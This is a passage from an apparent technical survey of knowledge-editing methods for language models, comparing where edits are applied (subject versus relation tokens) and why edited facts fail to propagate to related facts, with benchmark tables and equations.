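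The later heads may therefore store old facts that the edit didn't change, which fits Geva and colleagues' evidence that some heads encode facts in their own weights. But the added contexts name or describe the old answer, so the heads could be copying it from there. A context that brought back the old answer without hinting at it would be better evidence that the heads store it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* says that avoiding superficial edits is still an open problem.

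Holmov and colleagues also argue that suppression explains why facts that follow from an edit often don't change. They infer this without measuring whether such facts change. Overwriting could have the same result, because even if an edit completely erased the tower's location in Paris, the model could still separately associate the tower with France. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) proposes a different cause. It found that multi-step questions use additional attention heads in the middle and later layers, and argues that edits fail to propagate because they don't adapt these heads to the new fact.

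## What happens when the edit is made at the relation instead

An edit at "Tower" applies to every question about the tower because the model computes the vector at that token before it reads the relation. If this order causes spillover, an edit made after the model reads the relation should cause less of it. RETS, the method Liu and colleagues introduced in *Relation Also Knows*, changes an MLP's output at the last token of the relation, for example at "in" in "The Eiffel Tower is located in". This greatly reduced spillover to the entity's other attributes. But RETS damaged facts about other entities more than ROME did, and its edits carried over to fewer paraphrases.

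### Tracing the relation

To choose where to edit, Liu and colleagues ran ROME's tracing experiment with noise added to the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. They then restored MLP or attention outputs at one position at a time. The table gives the average gain in the right answer's probability across layers, in percentage points.

| Restored position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
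| Relation words before the name | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Last subject token | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| First relation token after the name | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Last relation token | 2.23 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

Low scores at the name are expected when the relation comes after it, because the noise can't reach the name's vectors and restoring them changes nothing. The experiment therefore can't show that these vectors matter less to recall.

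The high scores at the last relation token are also hard to interpret because this is the prompt's last token too, where all the information has to converge. In "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is", nearly all of the relation's meaning comes before the name, but "is" counts as the last relation token. A prompt such as "Where is the Eiffel Tower located? Answer:" would separate the end of the relation from the end of the prompt, but Liu and colleagues don't report testing one like this.

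Liu and colleagues also examined which words rank highest for the vector at the last relation token, using about 200 possible answers per relation from Wikidata. In GPT-2 XL, the share of such answers among the 50 top-ranked tokens rose until about layer 36 of 48. For "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the top tokens near that layer included English, Arabic, Hindi and Italian. They conclude that the model gathers possible answers to the relation at this token and then picks the right one. But the model predicts the next word from this same vector, so words of the right type would appear there however the model recalls facts.

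RETS can work even if this interpretation is wrong. By the last token of the prompt, the model can attend to both the subject and the relation, so an edit there can in principle depend on both.

### How RETS works

RETS follows ROME's procedure but at a different layer and token. It edits one MLP at about the depth where the possible answers stop accumulating, which is layer 36 in GPT-2 XL, 18 in GPT-J and 23 in Llama 2 7B. It takes the key $k_*$ from the last relation token, averaging over different prefixes as ROME does, and then finds the value $v_*$ with ROME's search.

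An edit with this key could easily apply to everyone's native language when it was meant only for Messi's. So Liu and colleagues add a term that protects other subjects. They collect keys $K_r$ at the same position from prompts about many subjects, along with the outputs $V_r$ that the MLP currently returns for them, and solve

$$\min_{W'} \; \|W'K - V\|^2 + \|W'K_r - V_r\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

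The solution has the same form as ROME's, with a larger matrix $M$ in place of $C$:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(M^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(M^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}, \qquad M = C + K_r K_r^\top$$

The added term weakens the edit along directions that are common at the end of factual prompts, just as $C$ weakens it along directions that are common in ordinary text. The remaining edit should be more specific to the edited subject. Liu and colleagues took the protected keys from 20,000 CounterFact prompts and drew their test prompts from the same dataset, so the constraint may work less well on other kinds of questions.

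### The trade-off

Liu and colleagues edited CounterFact facts one at a time. Both methods installed the new fact in at least 98% of cases. The table shows how far the edits carried over to paraphrases and how well they preserved other facts. R-Specificity measures relation specificity.

| Model and method | Paraphrases | Subject specificity | Relation specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
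| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 | 622.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 | 577.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS without the constraint | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 | 626.1 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 | 620.5 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 | 542.4 |
| GPT-J, RETS without the constraint | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 | 618.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 | not reported |
| Llama 2 7B, RETS | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 | not reported |

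Moving the edit to the relation raised relation specificity by 30 to 37 points in all three models. After the Messi edit, for example, GPT-2 XL still gave FC Barcelona as his club. This is good evidence that the edit's position matters, but two other explanations need ruling out.

RETS's lower success on paraphrases suggests that its edits are weaker, but that alone doesn't seem to explain its specificity. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's edits succeeded on only slightly more paraphrases than RETS's, yet MEMIT's relation specificity was much lower, at 61.3. Editing a later layer doesn't seem to explain the gain either. When Liu and colleagues tried different layers for edits at the last subject token, using 50 prompts, no layer gave as good a balance as RETS did in the middle and later layers.

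Editing at the relation lowered paraphrase success by 19 to 25 points and subject specificity by 5 to 14. Liu and colleagues call RETS the most balanced method, but its average over basic success and the three other measures was barely above ROME's in GPT-2 XL (79.7 against 78.4) and below it in GPT-J (80.7 against 81.7). On zsRE, the older dataset, RETS installed only 83.5% of new facts, compared with 99.8% for ROME.

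Fluency measures how varied the model's generated text is. It returned to normal without the constraint, so the constraint had lowered it. A related score compares text the model writes about the subject with text about things that really have the new property. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised this score from 34.7 to 42.0, while RETS lowered it to 32.6. Removing the constraint raised it only to 34.9. An edit that acts at the end of a particular phrase seems to have little effect on what the model writes about the subject when that phrase doesn't appear.

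### Why the damage moves to other entities

The keys at the last relation token contain little information about the subject. Liu and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.54 between keys for prompts with the same relation and different subjects, and 0.39 between keys for paraphrases of one fact. Changing the subject therefore moved the key less than changing the wording did, which helps explain why edits at this token damage facts about other subjects and work poorly on paraphrases.

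Models may also use some of the same units for a relation regardless of the subject. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in a model with 7 billion parameters, switching off 3,000 to 10,000 neurons linked to a relation substantially lowered accuracy on that relation in most of the cases tested. Accuracy on other relations fell little until more neurons were switched off. If such units dominate the key, an edit will apply to every subject that appears with the relation.

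The linear form of the edit makes it hard to avoid one kind of damage without causing the other. The factor $g(k)$, which sets the edit's strength on a prompt with key $k$, is linear in $k$. Suppose that the edit's key is the sum of a relation part $a$ and a subject part $b$. Then

$$g(a) + g(b) = g(k_*) = 1$$

The edit affects prompts with the same relation and an unrelated subject at a strength of about $g(a)$, and prompts with the same subject and an unrelated relation at about $g(b)$. Lowering either strength raises the other.

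The earlier two-coordinate example, with its invented numbers, can also show how the constraint changes the balance. Let the first coordinate now stand for "native speaker of" and the second for Messi, so the edit's key $(3, 1)$ combines the two. Let $M$ be the identity matrix without the constraint, and suppose the constraint adds 99 to its first diagonal entry because many of the protected prompts share the relation.

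| Prompt | Key | Strength without the constraint | Strength with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messi's native language | (3, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Another player's native language | (3, 0) | 90% | 8% |
| Another fact about Messi | (0, 1) | 10% | 92% |

The measured trade-off goes in the same direction but is much smaller. In GPT-2 XL, the constraint raised subject specificity from 35.1 to 68.6 and lowered relation specificity only from 86.9 to 78.5. Real keys probably aren't simple sums, and an edit at partial strength may be too weak to change an answer.

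To change Messi's native language without changing other facts about him or other people's native languages, an edit needs to respond to the combination of subject and relation. Its key could include a component that is active only when Messi and "native speaker of" occur together. Alternatively, the edit could apply only above a threshold. If the subject and relation each contributed half of the edit's strength, a threshold of three quarters would keep it off unless both matched.

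### Methods that use both the subject and the relation

Most methods still key their edits to the subject, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* lists relation-aware editing as future work. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) proposes editing low layers at the name and higher layers at the last position. But each edit can take effect without the other, so the two don't form a joint condition.

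The method with the best evidence is DiKE, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, tested directly on other facts about the edited entity. DiKE still uses the subject's key, so when the relation follows the name, it adds the same vector for every relation. It uses the relation to choose a vector that does less harm. A small trained network takes the entity's vector $h_s$ and the vector $h_r$ at the end of the prompt, and computes two parts:

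$$z_{\text{related}} = f(W_1 h_s + W_2 h_r), \qquad z_{\text{unrelated}} = f(W_3 h_s + W_4 h_r)$$

Here $f$ is a non-linear function. Training encourages the two parts to differ and to together contain enough information to rebuild $h_s$. When the related part replaces the entity's vector, the model should still state the fact being edited. When the unrelated part replaces it, the model should still state other facts about the entity.

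DiKE then searches for a change to the related part alone that makes the model predict the edited object. After rebuilding the entity's vector from the two parts, it changes the weights by

$$W' = W + (W_3^\top W_3 + I)^{-1}\,\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}}$ is the change that MEMIT's formula gives for the new vector. The inverse matrix shrinks the change in directions that strongly affect the unrelated part. In the earlier Messi example, the ideal result would be a vector that the reader for "native language" responds to and the reader for "club" ignores. However, $W_3$ is the same for all edits, so this last step protects the same directions whichever relation the edit concerns.

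Zhang and colleagues built a dataset, FINE-KED, to test other facts about the edited subject. DiKE had the highest relation specificity of all the methods they tested on each model, and it installed at least 97% of the new facts. These are the average scores:

| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | DiKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 65.8 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| GPT-J | 87.6 | 50.3 | 59.7 | 57.2 | 71.3 |
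| Llama 3 8B | 80.9 | 53.0 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 70.6 |

DiKE avoided between a third and two thirds of the loss that ROME caused, and most of RETS's drawbacks. On CounterFact, its edits to Llama 3 scored 96.6 on paraphrases, and subject specificity was 82.8, down from 85.9 before editing. Adding other facts about the subject as constraints on each MEMIT edit is simpler and gave about half of DiKE's improvement over MEMIT in Llama 3. It raised MEMIT's score to 66.3, but someone has to supply those facts for every edit.

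FINE-KED may be an easier test than R-Specificity. Its sample prompts, such as "The place of death of {} is", put some or all of the relation before the name, where it can affect the subject's key, so some of the protection could come from differences between keys. Those differences could also explain why DiKE still installed nearly all of its edits in most models when Zhang and colleagues made up to eight edits to one subject at once. If the keys had been identical, MEMIT's formula would have averaged the requested changes.

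*SUIT* (2025) takes a similar approach, limiting the added vector to features that match the target attribute and the key to features specific to the entity.

Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, use a threshold instead. Their method adds a vector $u_i$ for each edit, multiplied by a gate:

$$\text{output} = Wh + \sum_i g_i(h)\,u_i, \qquad g_i(h) = \phi\big(\alpha_i(v_i \cdot \bar h - \tau_i)\big)$$

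Here $h$ is the input to the MLP's second matrix, and $\bar h$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The function $\phi$ is zero until the match between $v_i$ and $\bar h$ comes close to the threshold $\tau_i$, and $\alpha_i$ sets how sharply the gate opens. Li and colleagues trained the gates on full requests, using paraphrases as positive examples and prompts about the same subject with a different relation as difficult negative examples.

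In 86% of cases, the learned match picked the right edit over 16 others with the same subject but different relations, compared with 31% for the raw activations. When Li and colleagues put hundreds of edits into three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at least 95.5% of edits succeeded and at least 98.1% of out-of-scope answers stayed the same. They don't report a separate score for the edited subject's other facts in these full tests.

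ALOE's weakness is again paraphrases, where it succeeded in only 22% to 47% of cases. In Llama 3.1, the gate value averaged 0.860 for original requests and 0.057 for rephrased ones, so most rephrased questions didn't trigger the edit.

In diffusion language models, an edit at the name can be keyed to both the subject and the relation. These models fill in masked words anywhere in a text and read in both directions, so the vector at a name can depend on the words that follow. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the last subject token is still the best place for MEMIT edits. In LLaDA-1.5, 95% of edits succeeded there, compared with 41% at the next token. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced how the relation gets into the key. In LLaDA-8B, the first attention layer copies information about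 the relation's wording to the name. When they let the name's tokens attend only to the relation in that layer, the layer kept 84% of its effect on the answer.

Edits made at the relation can also fail to carry over to paraphrases, because the key depends on the relation's wording. ROME-style edits to LLaDA-8B carried over to 53.7% of paraphrases. Guo and colleagues raised this to 67.9% by fitting one value to many partly masked versions of the statement and averaging their keys. The same change raised the rate in Dream-7B from 72.1% to 99.2%. The LLaDA edits affected prompts about other subjects at only about 3% of full strength. Guo and colleagues didn't test other relations of the edited subject, so it's unknown whether averaging the keys reduces spillover to them.

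## Why facts that follow from an edit often stay unchanged

After an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to New York, models often still give France as its country, even though the prompt names the tower and the full edit applies to it.

### Six tests for one edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark to measure both propagation and spillover. They call everything that an edit should change its ripple effect. Moving Rome from Italy to France would have a large one, because the Colosseum's country and the language spoken in Rome would have to change too. (Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, use the same term only for unwanted damage.)

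The benchmark covers facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. The paper illustrates its six criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Criterion | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Prince is now one of them |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | They now include Carminowe's profession |
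| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe is now one of them, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe is now one of them |
| Preservation | Who are Prince's other siblings? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

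Preservation and relation specificity test whether the edit leaves other facts alone. The other four criteria test propagation.

Cohen and colleagues generated the questions from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, using templates and logical rules they wrote by hand for 54 relations. For each relation, they listed the other relations that depend on it. If a person's mother changes, for example, their siblings, aunts and uncles should change too. The rules give the new answers for the logical generalization questions. The relation specificity questions use facts about the subject whose relations aren't on the list. For one compositionality test, they combined the edit with a fact about the new object, and for the other, with a fact that links another entity to the subject.

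The dataset has 2,000 edits based on recent additions to Wikidata, 1,000 on random facts, and 1,000 on facts about popular entities, defined as those with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. (The paper gives the total as 5,000, but these add up to 4,000.) The recent edits use real facts, while the random and popular edits insert a false object of the right type, such as London as the capital of France. Each edit comes with 19 to 27 questions on average.

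Before scoring a method, Cohen and colleagues dropped the edits that had failed and the questions that relied on facts the model didn't know beforehand. For example, if an edit changed who someone's mother was, they checked that the model could name the new mother's other children before asking about that person's siblings. For GPT-J, this left about a third of the questions on recent and random facts, and three quarters of those on popular entities. The scores therefore measure how well edits propagate when the model has both the new fact and the background knowledge it needs.

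### What the first results showed

The original tests used models that are now old. These are the average scores for GPT-2 XL over the three kinds of edits, in percent:

| Criterion | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Compositionality I | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Compositionality II | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

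No method reached 40% on any of these criteria, but every method scored at least 86.8% on aliases with every model. ROME's average over all six criteria rose with model size, from a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion.

Popular entities were the hardest for logical generalization. With ROME, GPT-J scored 53.8% after edits to random entities and only 5.5% after edits to popular ones. The gap was smaller in GPT-NeoX, which scored 61.6% and 36.4%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular entities are harder because more of their facts depend on the edit. The popular subjects had 115 Wikidata facts on average, compared with 13 for the random ones. But the filter removed far more of the questions about random entities, so the remaining questions may also differ in difficulty.

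Most wrong answers weren't the old ones. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models:

| Model | Old answer | No real answer, such as "unknown" | Wrong object or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-NeoX | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| LLaMA 7B | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |

An edit that fails to propagate therefore often disturbs the old answer without producing the right new one. However, the sample seems to include failures on relation specificity, where giving the old answer counts as a success, so the share of old answers among the facts that should have changed was probably higher than the table suggests.

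### Stating the new fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues also tried editing by prompt, which leaves the weights alone. They put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" in front of each question to state the new fact. On edits to popular entities, LLaMA 7B did far better this way than with ROME:

| Criterion | ROME | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 37.4 | 85.1 |
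| Compositionality II | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Relation specificity | 20.6 | 78.0 |

The two columns may cover somewhat different edits, because the benchmark scores each method only on the edits it installed, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences. LLaMA drew many of the right conclusions when it read the new fact, so a general inability to reason can't explain why it missed them after ROME's edits.

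One likely reason is that the prompt contains the new object's name. The model can retrieve facts about Carminowe at the last token of his name, as it would in any other text, and use them when it processes the rest of the prompt. After a ROME edit, the prompt contains only Prince's name, whose vector the edit has changed.

Prompting also has weaknesses. GPT-3, a much larger model than LLaMA, scored only 31.0% on logical generalization for popular entities. In a sample of 100 such questions, it declined to answer 49% of the time, compared with 28% for LLaMA. GPT-3 may have scored low because it declined more often to answer questions about imaginary facts, rather than because it was worse at reasoning from them.

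### Facts that depend on another entity's key

ROME and MEMIT fail to change some facts that follow from an edit because their edits are tied to the subject's key and hardly affect prompts about other entities. If an edit makes Carminowe a sibling of Prince, then Prince is also a sibling of Carminowe. But a question about Carminowe's siblings contains his name and not Prince's, so the model answers it as it did before. Changing both answers requires two edits.

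This one-way pattern isn't unique to ROME. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) cites research on the "reversal curse", in which a model that can state "A is B" can't state "B is A".

A question about "the founder of Paisley Park Records" is more complicated because it refers to Prince without naming him. The model may not identify him until after the layer that contains the edit. Even if it does so earlier, the edit applies only if the resulting vector is similar enough to the one that Prince's name produces.

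The question about the professions of Prince's siblings names Prince, so the edit acts at full strength. But ROME optimized the new value only to make "Nicholas Carminowe" the likely next words after a prompt about siblings. It didn't check whether the model could then use that value to retrieve Carminowe's profession. A strong edit may just make the model answer "Nicholas Carminowe" again, as happened in the overfitting tests on questions that require a further step.

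Whether an edit changes other facts about its subject, such as the Eiffel Tower's country, depends on the relation's reader, as in the earlier Messi example. The reader for "country" has to turn the edited vector into a high score for the United States. The answer stays France if the reader responds more to the information about Paris that remains in the vector, or if the old answer comes from weights the edit didn't touch.

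If this account is right, edits should nearly always fail on reversed facts and have mixed results on other facts about the same subject. RippleEdits can't test this directly because its logical generalization score combines questions about the subject, the old object and the new object.

The high alias scores are a problem for this account, because "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" end in different tokens and should therefore produce different keys. Early layers may bring the two keys closer together before they reach the edited layer. The scores may also have been unusually high. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) later found in *ChainEdit* that MEMIT scored 75.7% on aliases in Llama 3 8B and 59.7% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which doesn't use subject keys, scored 99% in both.

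Subject keys can't be the whole explanation, because LoRA scored only 23.7% on logical generalization in Llama 3, little better than MEMIT's 18.6%. Most editing methods train a model to produce one statement and perhaps its paraphrases, which doesn't require the model to work out what follows from that statement.

### Similar gradients and facts that move together

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a property that predicts which facts will change, whatever the method. Their measure, GradSim, compares the gradients of two facts, which show how each weight affects the probability of the answer:

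$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Here $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and answer for the edited fact, $q_y$ and $a_y$ are those for a related fact, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A first-order approximation shows why this might work. If a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient $g_x$ makes $a_x$ more likely, the other answer's probability changes by about

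$$\Delta P(a_y \mid q_y) \approx \eta\, g_x \cdot g_y$$

When the gradients for two answers point the same way, a small gradient step that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. When the gradients are perpendicular, the step leaves the second answer almost unchanged. This only suggests a tendency for ROME and MEMIT, because their edits aren't small gradient steps.

In one of the paper's examples, an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria should also change his main language to Arabic. Qin and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, using mainly the popular part of RippleEdits. They measured how often the edited model gave the right new answer in 50 samples, and how much more likely that answer had become. GradSim had a correlation of up to 0.85 with these results.

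The data points formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues think correspond to successful and failed edits. A difference between the clusters can produce a high correlation even when GradSim predicts little within either one. Qin and colleagues also note that they haven't established a causal relationship.

Three kinds of failure show that similar gradients don't track logic:

| Failure | Example | Gradient similarity |
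|---|---|---|
| Negation | "DiCaprio is not a citizen of" also yields Syria | Very high between the statement and its negation |
| Over-ripple | The model gives his language as Syria | Higher for the wrong answer, Syria, than for Arabic |
| Change of language | An edit in English doesn't carry over to Chinese, or the reverse | Mostly near zero |

The paper's abstract attributes all three failures to very low gradient similarity, but its results show that a statement and its negation have similar gradients, so an edit makes "Syria" more likely after both. GradSim is better understood as indicating which answers change together, whether or not they should. The third case used Baichuan, a model trained on both languages. It evidently stored the two versions of a fact separately enough that one could change without the other.

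*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) retested GradSim on facts that an edit wasn't meant to change, using five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, with 1,000 pairs of facts per model. GradSim's rank correlation with the size of the change ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. CLaRE, a simpler measure, did better, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.92. It is the cosine similarity between two facts' vectors at the last subject token, in the last of the layers that matter most for recall.

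CLaRE's success fits the account based on keys. Two facts about one entity always have a CLaRE score of 1 when the relation comes after the name, so part of the correlation could come simply from separating pairs that share a subject from pairs that don't. Baser and colleagues also chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects under one of the methods, AlphaEdit, and choosing pairs this way tends to raise correlations. They measured only the size of each change, so a high score doesn't indicate whether an entailed fact will change to the right answer.

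Huang and colleagues found that related facts were most likely to change correctly when their keys were moderately similar to the edited fact's key. When the keys were very similar, propagation could get worse again if the facts needed different new answers. The edit changes such facts in nearly the same way, which makes it hard to give them different answers.

### Whether an edit determines what else should change

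Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody knows the right answers after an edit, although these tests all assume that someone does. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, a long-standing philosophical problem of how a rational agent should take in new information, and list twelve open problems.

The most relevant problem here is that of many possible worlds. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the new fact doesn't determine which. Simple edits raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, they might live in many other places.

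Hase and colleagues add that the right conclusion depends on the model's existing beliefs, which benchmarks don't usually measure. Edits also come without context, such as who claims that the Space Needle is in London and on what evidence. And many consequences are only probable. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much.

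One reply is that a benchmark can test only consequences that follow by strict logical rules. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince must be Carminowe's sibling. Similarly, a fact stated about someone under one name must hold under an alias, as long as both names refer to the same person. Testing these consequences doesn't require judging which possible world is most likely, and a model that states the edited fact but contradicts its reverse has made a mistake.

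The reply works less well for rules that combine the edit with another fact. Dong and colleagues give the example of a rule that siblings have the same father. If an edit makes two people with different fathers siblings, the old facts about their fathers can't both stay. Either one could change, depending on which family adopted the other's child, so logic alone doesn't determine which to give up.

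RippleEdits has this problem in its own examples. When an edit makes Carminowe a sibling of Prince, Prince's mother should stay the same. But the paper also describes a rule that siblings have the same mother, which would replace Prince's mother with Carminowe's. The rule doesn't always hold, because half-siblings can have different mothers.

For other combinations, the choice is easy. Nobody would interpret an edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in New York as meaning that New York has moved to France, though the two are logically compatible. Most compositionality questions likewise assume that the facts on either side of the edit stay fixed, which is usually the natural reading.

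The objection is also weaker for the recent facts in RippleEdits, because they describe real changes that have real consequences. ROME's scores for logical generalization were low there too, between 15% and 27% in four models. LLaMA scored 16.7% with ROME and 59.6% with the new fact in the prompt. Disputed answers may lower both scores, but they don't explain the gap between them. The objection still affects how to interpret some failures, because "unknown" may be the best answer when an edit leaves a question open.

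Hase and colleagues also built a test in which the right answer is known. They wrote rules for an artificial world based on Wikidata, such as how a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. Then they generated 204 million tokens of text about this world and trained a small language model (83 million parameters) on it. They used a Bayesian model fitted to the same data to calculate how probable each fact should be after an edit.

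The edits used a rank-one form of LoRA. The edited model always gave the requested new fact. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to another question about the same subject, the model's answer matched the Bayesian answer in only 1% of cases. In one example, changing where a writer had studied should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but didn't. The edits had almost no effect on facts about other subjects.

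These consequences are probable, so the result complements RippleEdits, which tests consequences that are certain or supposedly certain. The model was very small, and even before the edits it hadn't learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean. A larger model might do better.

### Writing the consequences into the weights

A direct way to make an edit propagate is to work out its consequences first and then edit those facts too. Dong and colleagues' ChainEdit does this with rules mined from Wikidata, such as "a person's mother is the spouse of their father". A language model judges which rules are true or usually true. When someone edits Alice's father to be Carol, ChainEdit asks the model who Carol's spouse is and adds a second edit that makes this person Alice's mother. The table shows results for single edits to Llama 3 8B, with the two compositionality tests combined:

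| Method | Edit success | Logical generalization | Compositionality | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 18.6 | 34.3 | 38.0 |
| MEMIT with ChainEdit | 90.0 | 58.7 | 37.4 | 41.9 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 98.8 | 19.3 | 33.2 | 40.1 |
| MEMIT-Merge with ChainEdit | 98.2 | 61.5 | 39.5 | 39.6 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 23.7 | 41.7 | 45.6 |
| LoRA with ChainEdit | 99.9 | 65.7 | 51.0 | 48.2 |

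Logical generalization roughly tripled with every method. MEMIT's success on the original edit fell because the added facts often concern the same subject and so share its key. MEMIT-Merge largely avoided this loss. ChainEdit derived the added facts in advance, using rules for the same relations that the benchmark tests, so a large improvement in logical generalization is to be expected and doesn't mean that the models learned to draw conclusions themselves.

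Dong and colleagues also tested whether missing background knowledge explains the failures by keeping only the questions whose intermediate facts Llama 3 already knew. MEMIT-Merge alone still scored just 19.5% on logical generalization, compared with 71.0% with ChainEdit. Stating the intermediate facts in the prompt raised MEMIT-Merge's score alone to 33.1%, so the edited model usually didn't combine the premises even when all of them were available.

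Compositionality rose much more when the prompt stated the intermediate facts, from 33.2% to 68.4%. But these facts can reveal the answer. A prompt asking for the profession of Prince's sibling would first state Carminowe's profession, which the model could copy. A prompt asking for the siblings of the label's founder would first identify the founder as Prince, which triggers the edit.

Some later tests also edit related facts, so comparing scores from different years can be misleading. In Huang and colleagues' tests on popular entities, ROME scored 52.6% on logical generalization in GPT-J, almost ten times the 5.5% that Cohen and colleagues reported for the same model and method. ROME hadn't improved, but Huang and colleagues had every method edit the neighboring facts as well, and they didn't filter the questions in the same way.

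Joint Neighborhood Optimization chooses the new values for an edit and its consequences together. It pulls the values closer together when their keys are similar, and limits the size of changes that could affect facts worth preserving. It rejects edits when it can't find good values, which happens about 4% of the time. In Llama 3 8B, it scored 72.1% on logical generalization, compared with 53.8% for ROME under the same conditions. It scored 58.2% on compositionality, compared with 37.3%, and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 36.1%. Propagation and specificity can therefore improve together, at least when someone lists which facts to change and which to keep.

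Filtering questions also makes scores hard to compare between kinds of models. Park and Jo ran 100 RippleEdits edits on diffusion language models and on ordinary ones. Depending on the condition, between 18 and 99 of them passed the benchmark's check for success, so each score came from a different set of edits. The diffusion models scored within or above the range of the ordinary ones, but Park and Jo decline to conclude that diffusion models handle related facts better.

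### Training an editor to propagate

Like MEND, PropMEND trains a second network that turns the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. MEND trains this network to produce changes that let the model answer paraphrases of the fact, while PropMEND trains it to produce changes that let the model answer questions that follow from the fact.

Liu and colleagues found a weakness in RippleEdits. Of the 2,959 test questions whose answers depended on the edit, 1,373 had an answer that appeared word for word in the edited statement, so a model could get them right by repeating the edited object. Ordinary training on the new statement raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model's score on these questions from 11.6% to 76.0%, but lowered its score on the harder remaining questions from 9.2% to 7.8%. MEMIT reached 12.7% on the harder questions, and PropMEND and prompting both reached 22.4%. Even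 the best scores may be low because the small model had learned little about the obscure entities involved.

Liu and colleagues therefore built a second test around well-known entities. Each edit introduces an invented person or company, such as someone who was born in the United States and later lived in South Korea and China. A typical question is what currency is used in the country where this person was born. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The columns group the questions by whether their entities and relations had appeared in PropMEND's training.

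| Method | Both seen | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| New fact in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

PropMEND performed as well as prompting on familiar entities and relations, so a change to the weights can support this kind of reasoning. Its performance depended mostly on the training objective. When Liu and colleagues took a version that edits fewer layers and trained it on paraphrases instead, its score on familiar material fell from 56.7% to 10.6%.

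But PropMEND's ability to update related facts was mostly limited to the entities and relations it was trained on. Even with a much larger second network and more training data, it scored 98.5% on familiar material but only 17.8% when both entities and relations were new. Prompting's score dropped far less, presumably because prompting relies on the model's general ability to use information in its context.

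Some systems build on this ability by keeping new facts outside the model, in a collection of documents or a knowledge graph, and finding the relevant ones when a question arrives. ChainEdit instead uses a graph to choose which weight changes to make, and the edited model then answers on its own. If an external system gives the right country for the Eiffel Tower, the answer may come from the search or from rules applied to the graph, while the model's weights may still encode that the tower is in France. Baser and colleagues note that the retrieved text may also be wrong, or that the model may misinterpret it.

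## Whether an entity's attributes form one bundle

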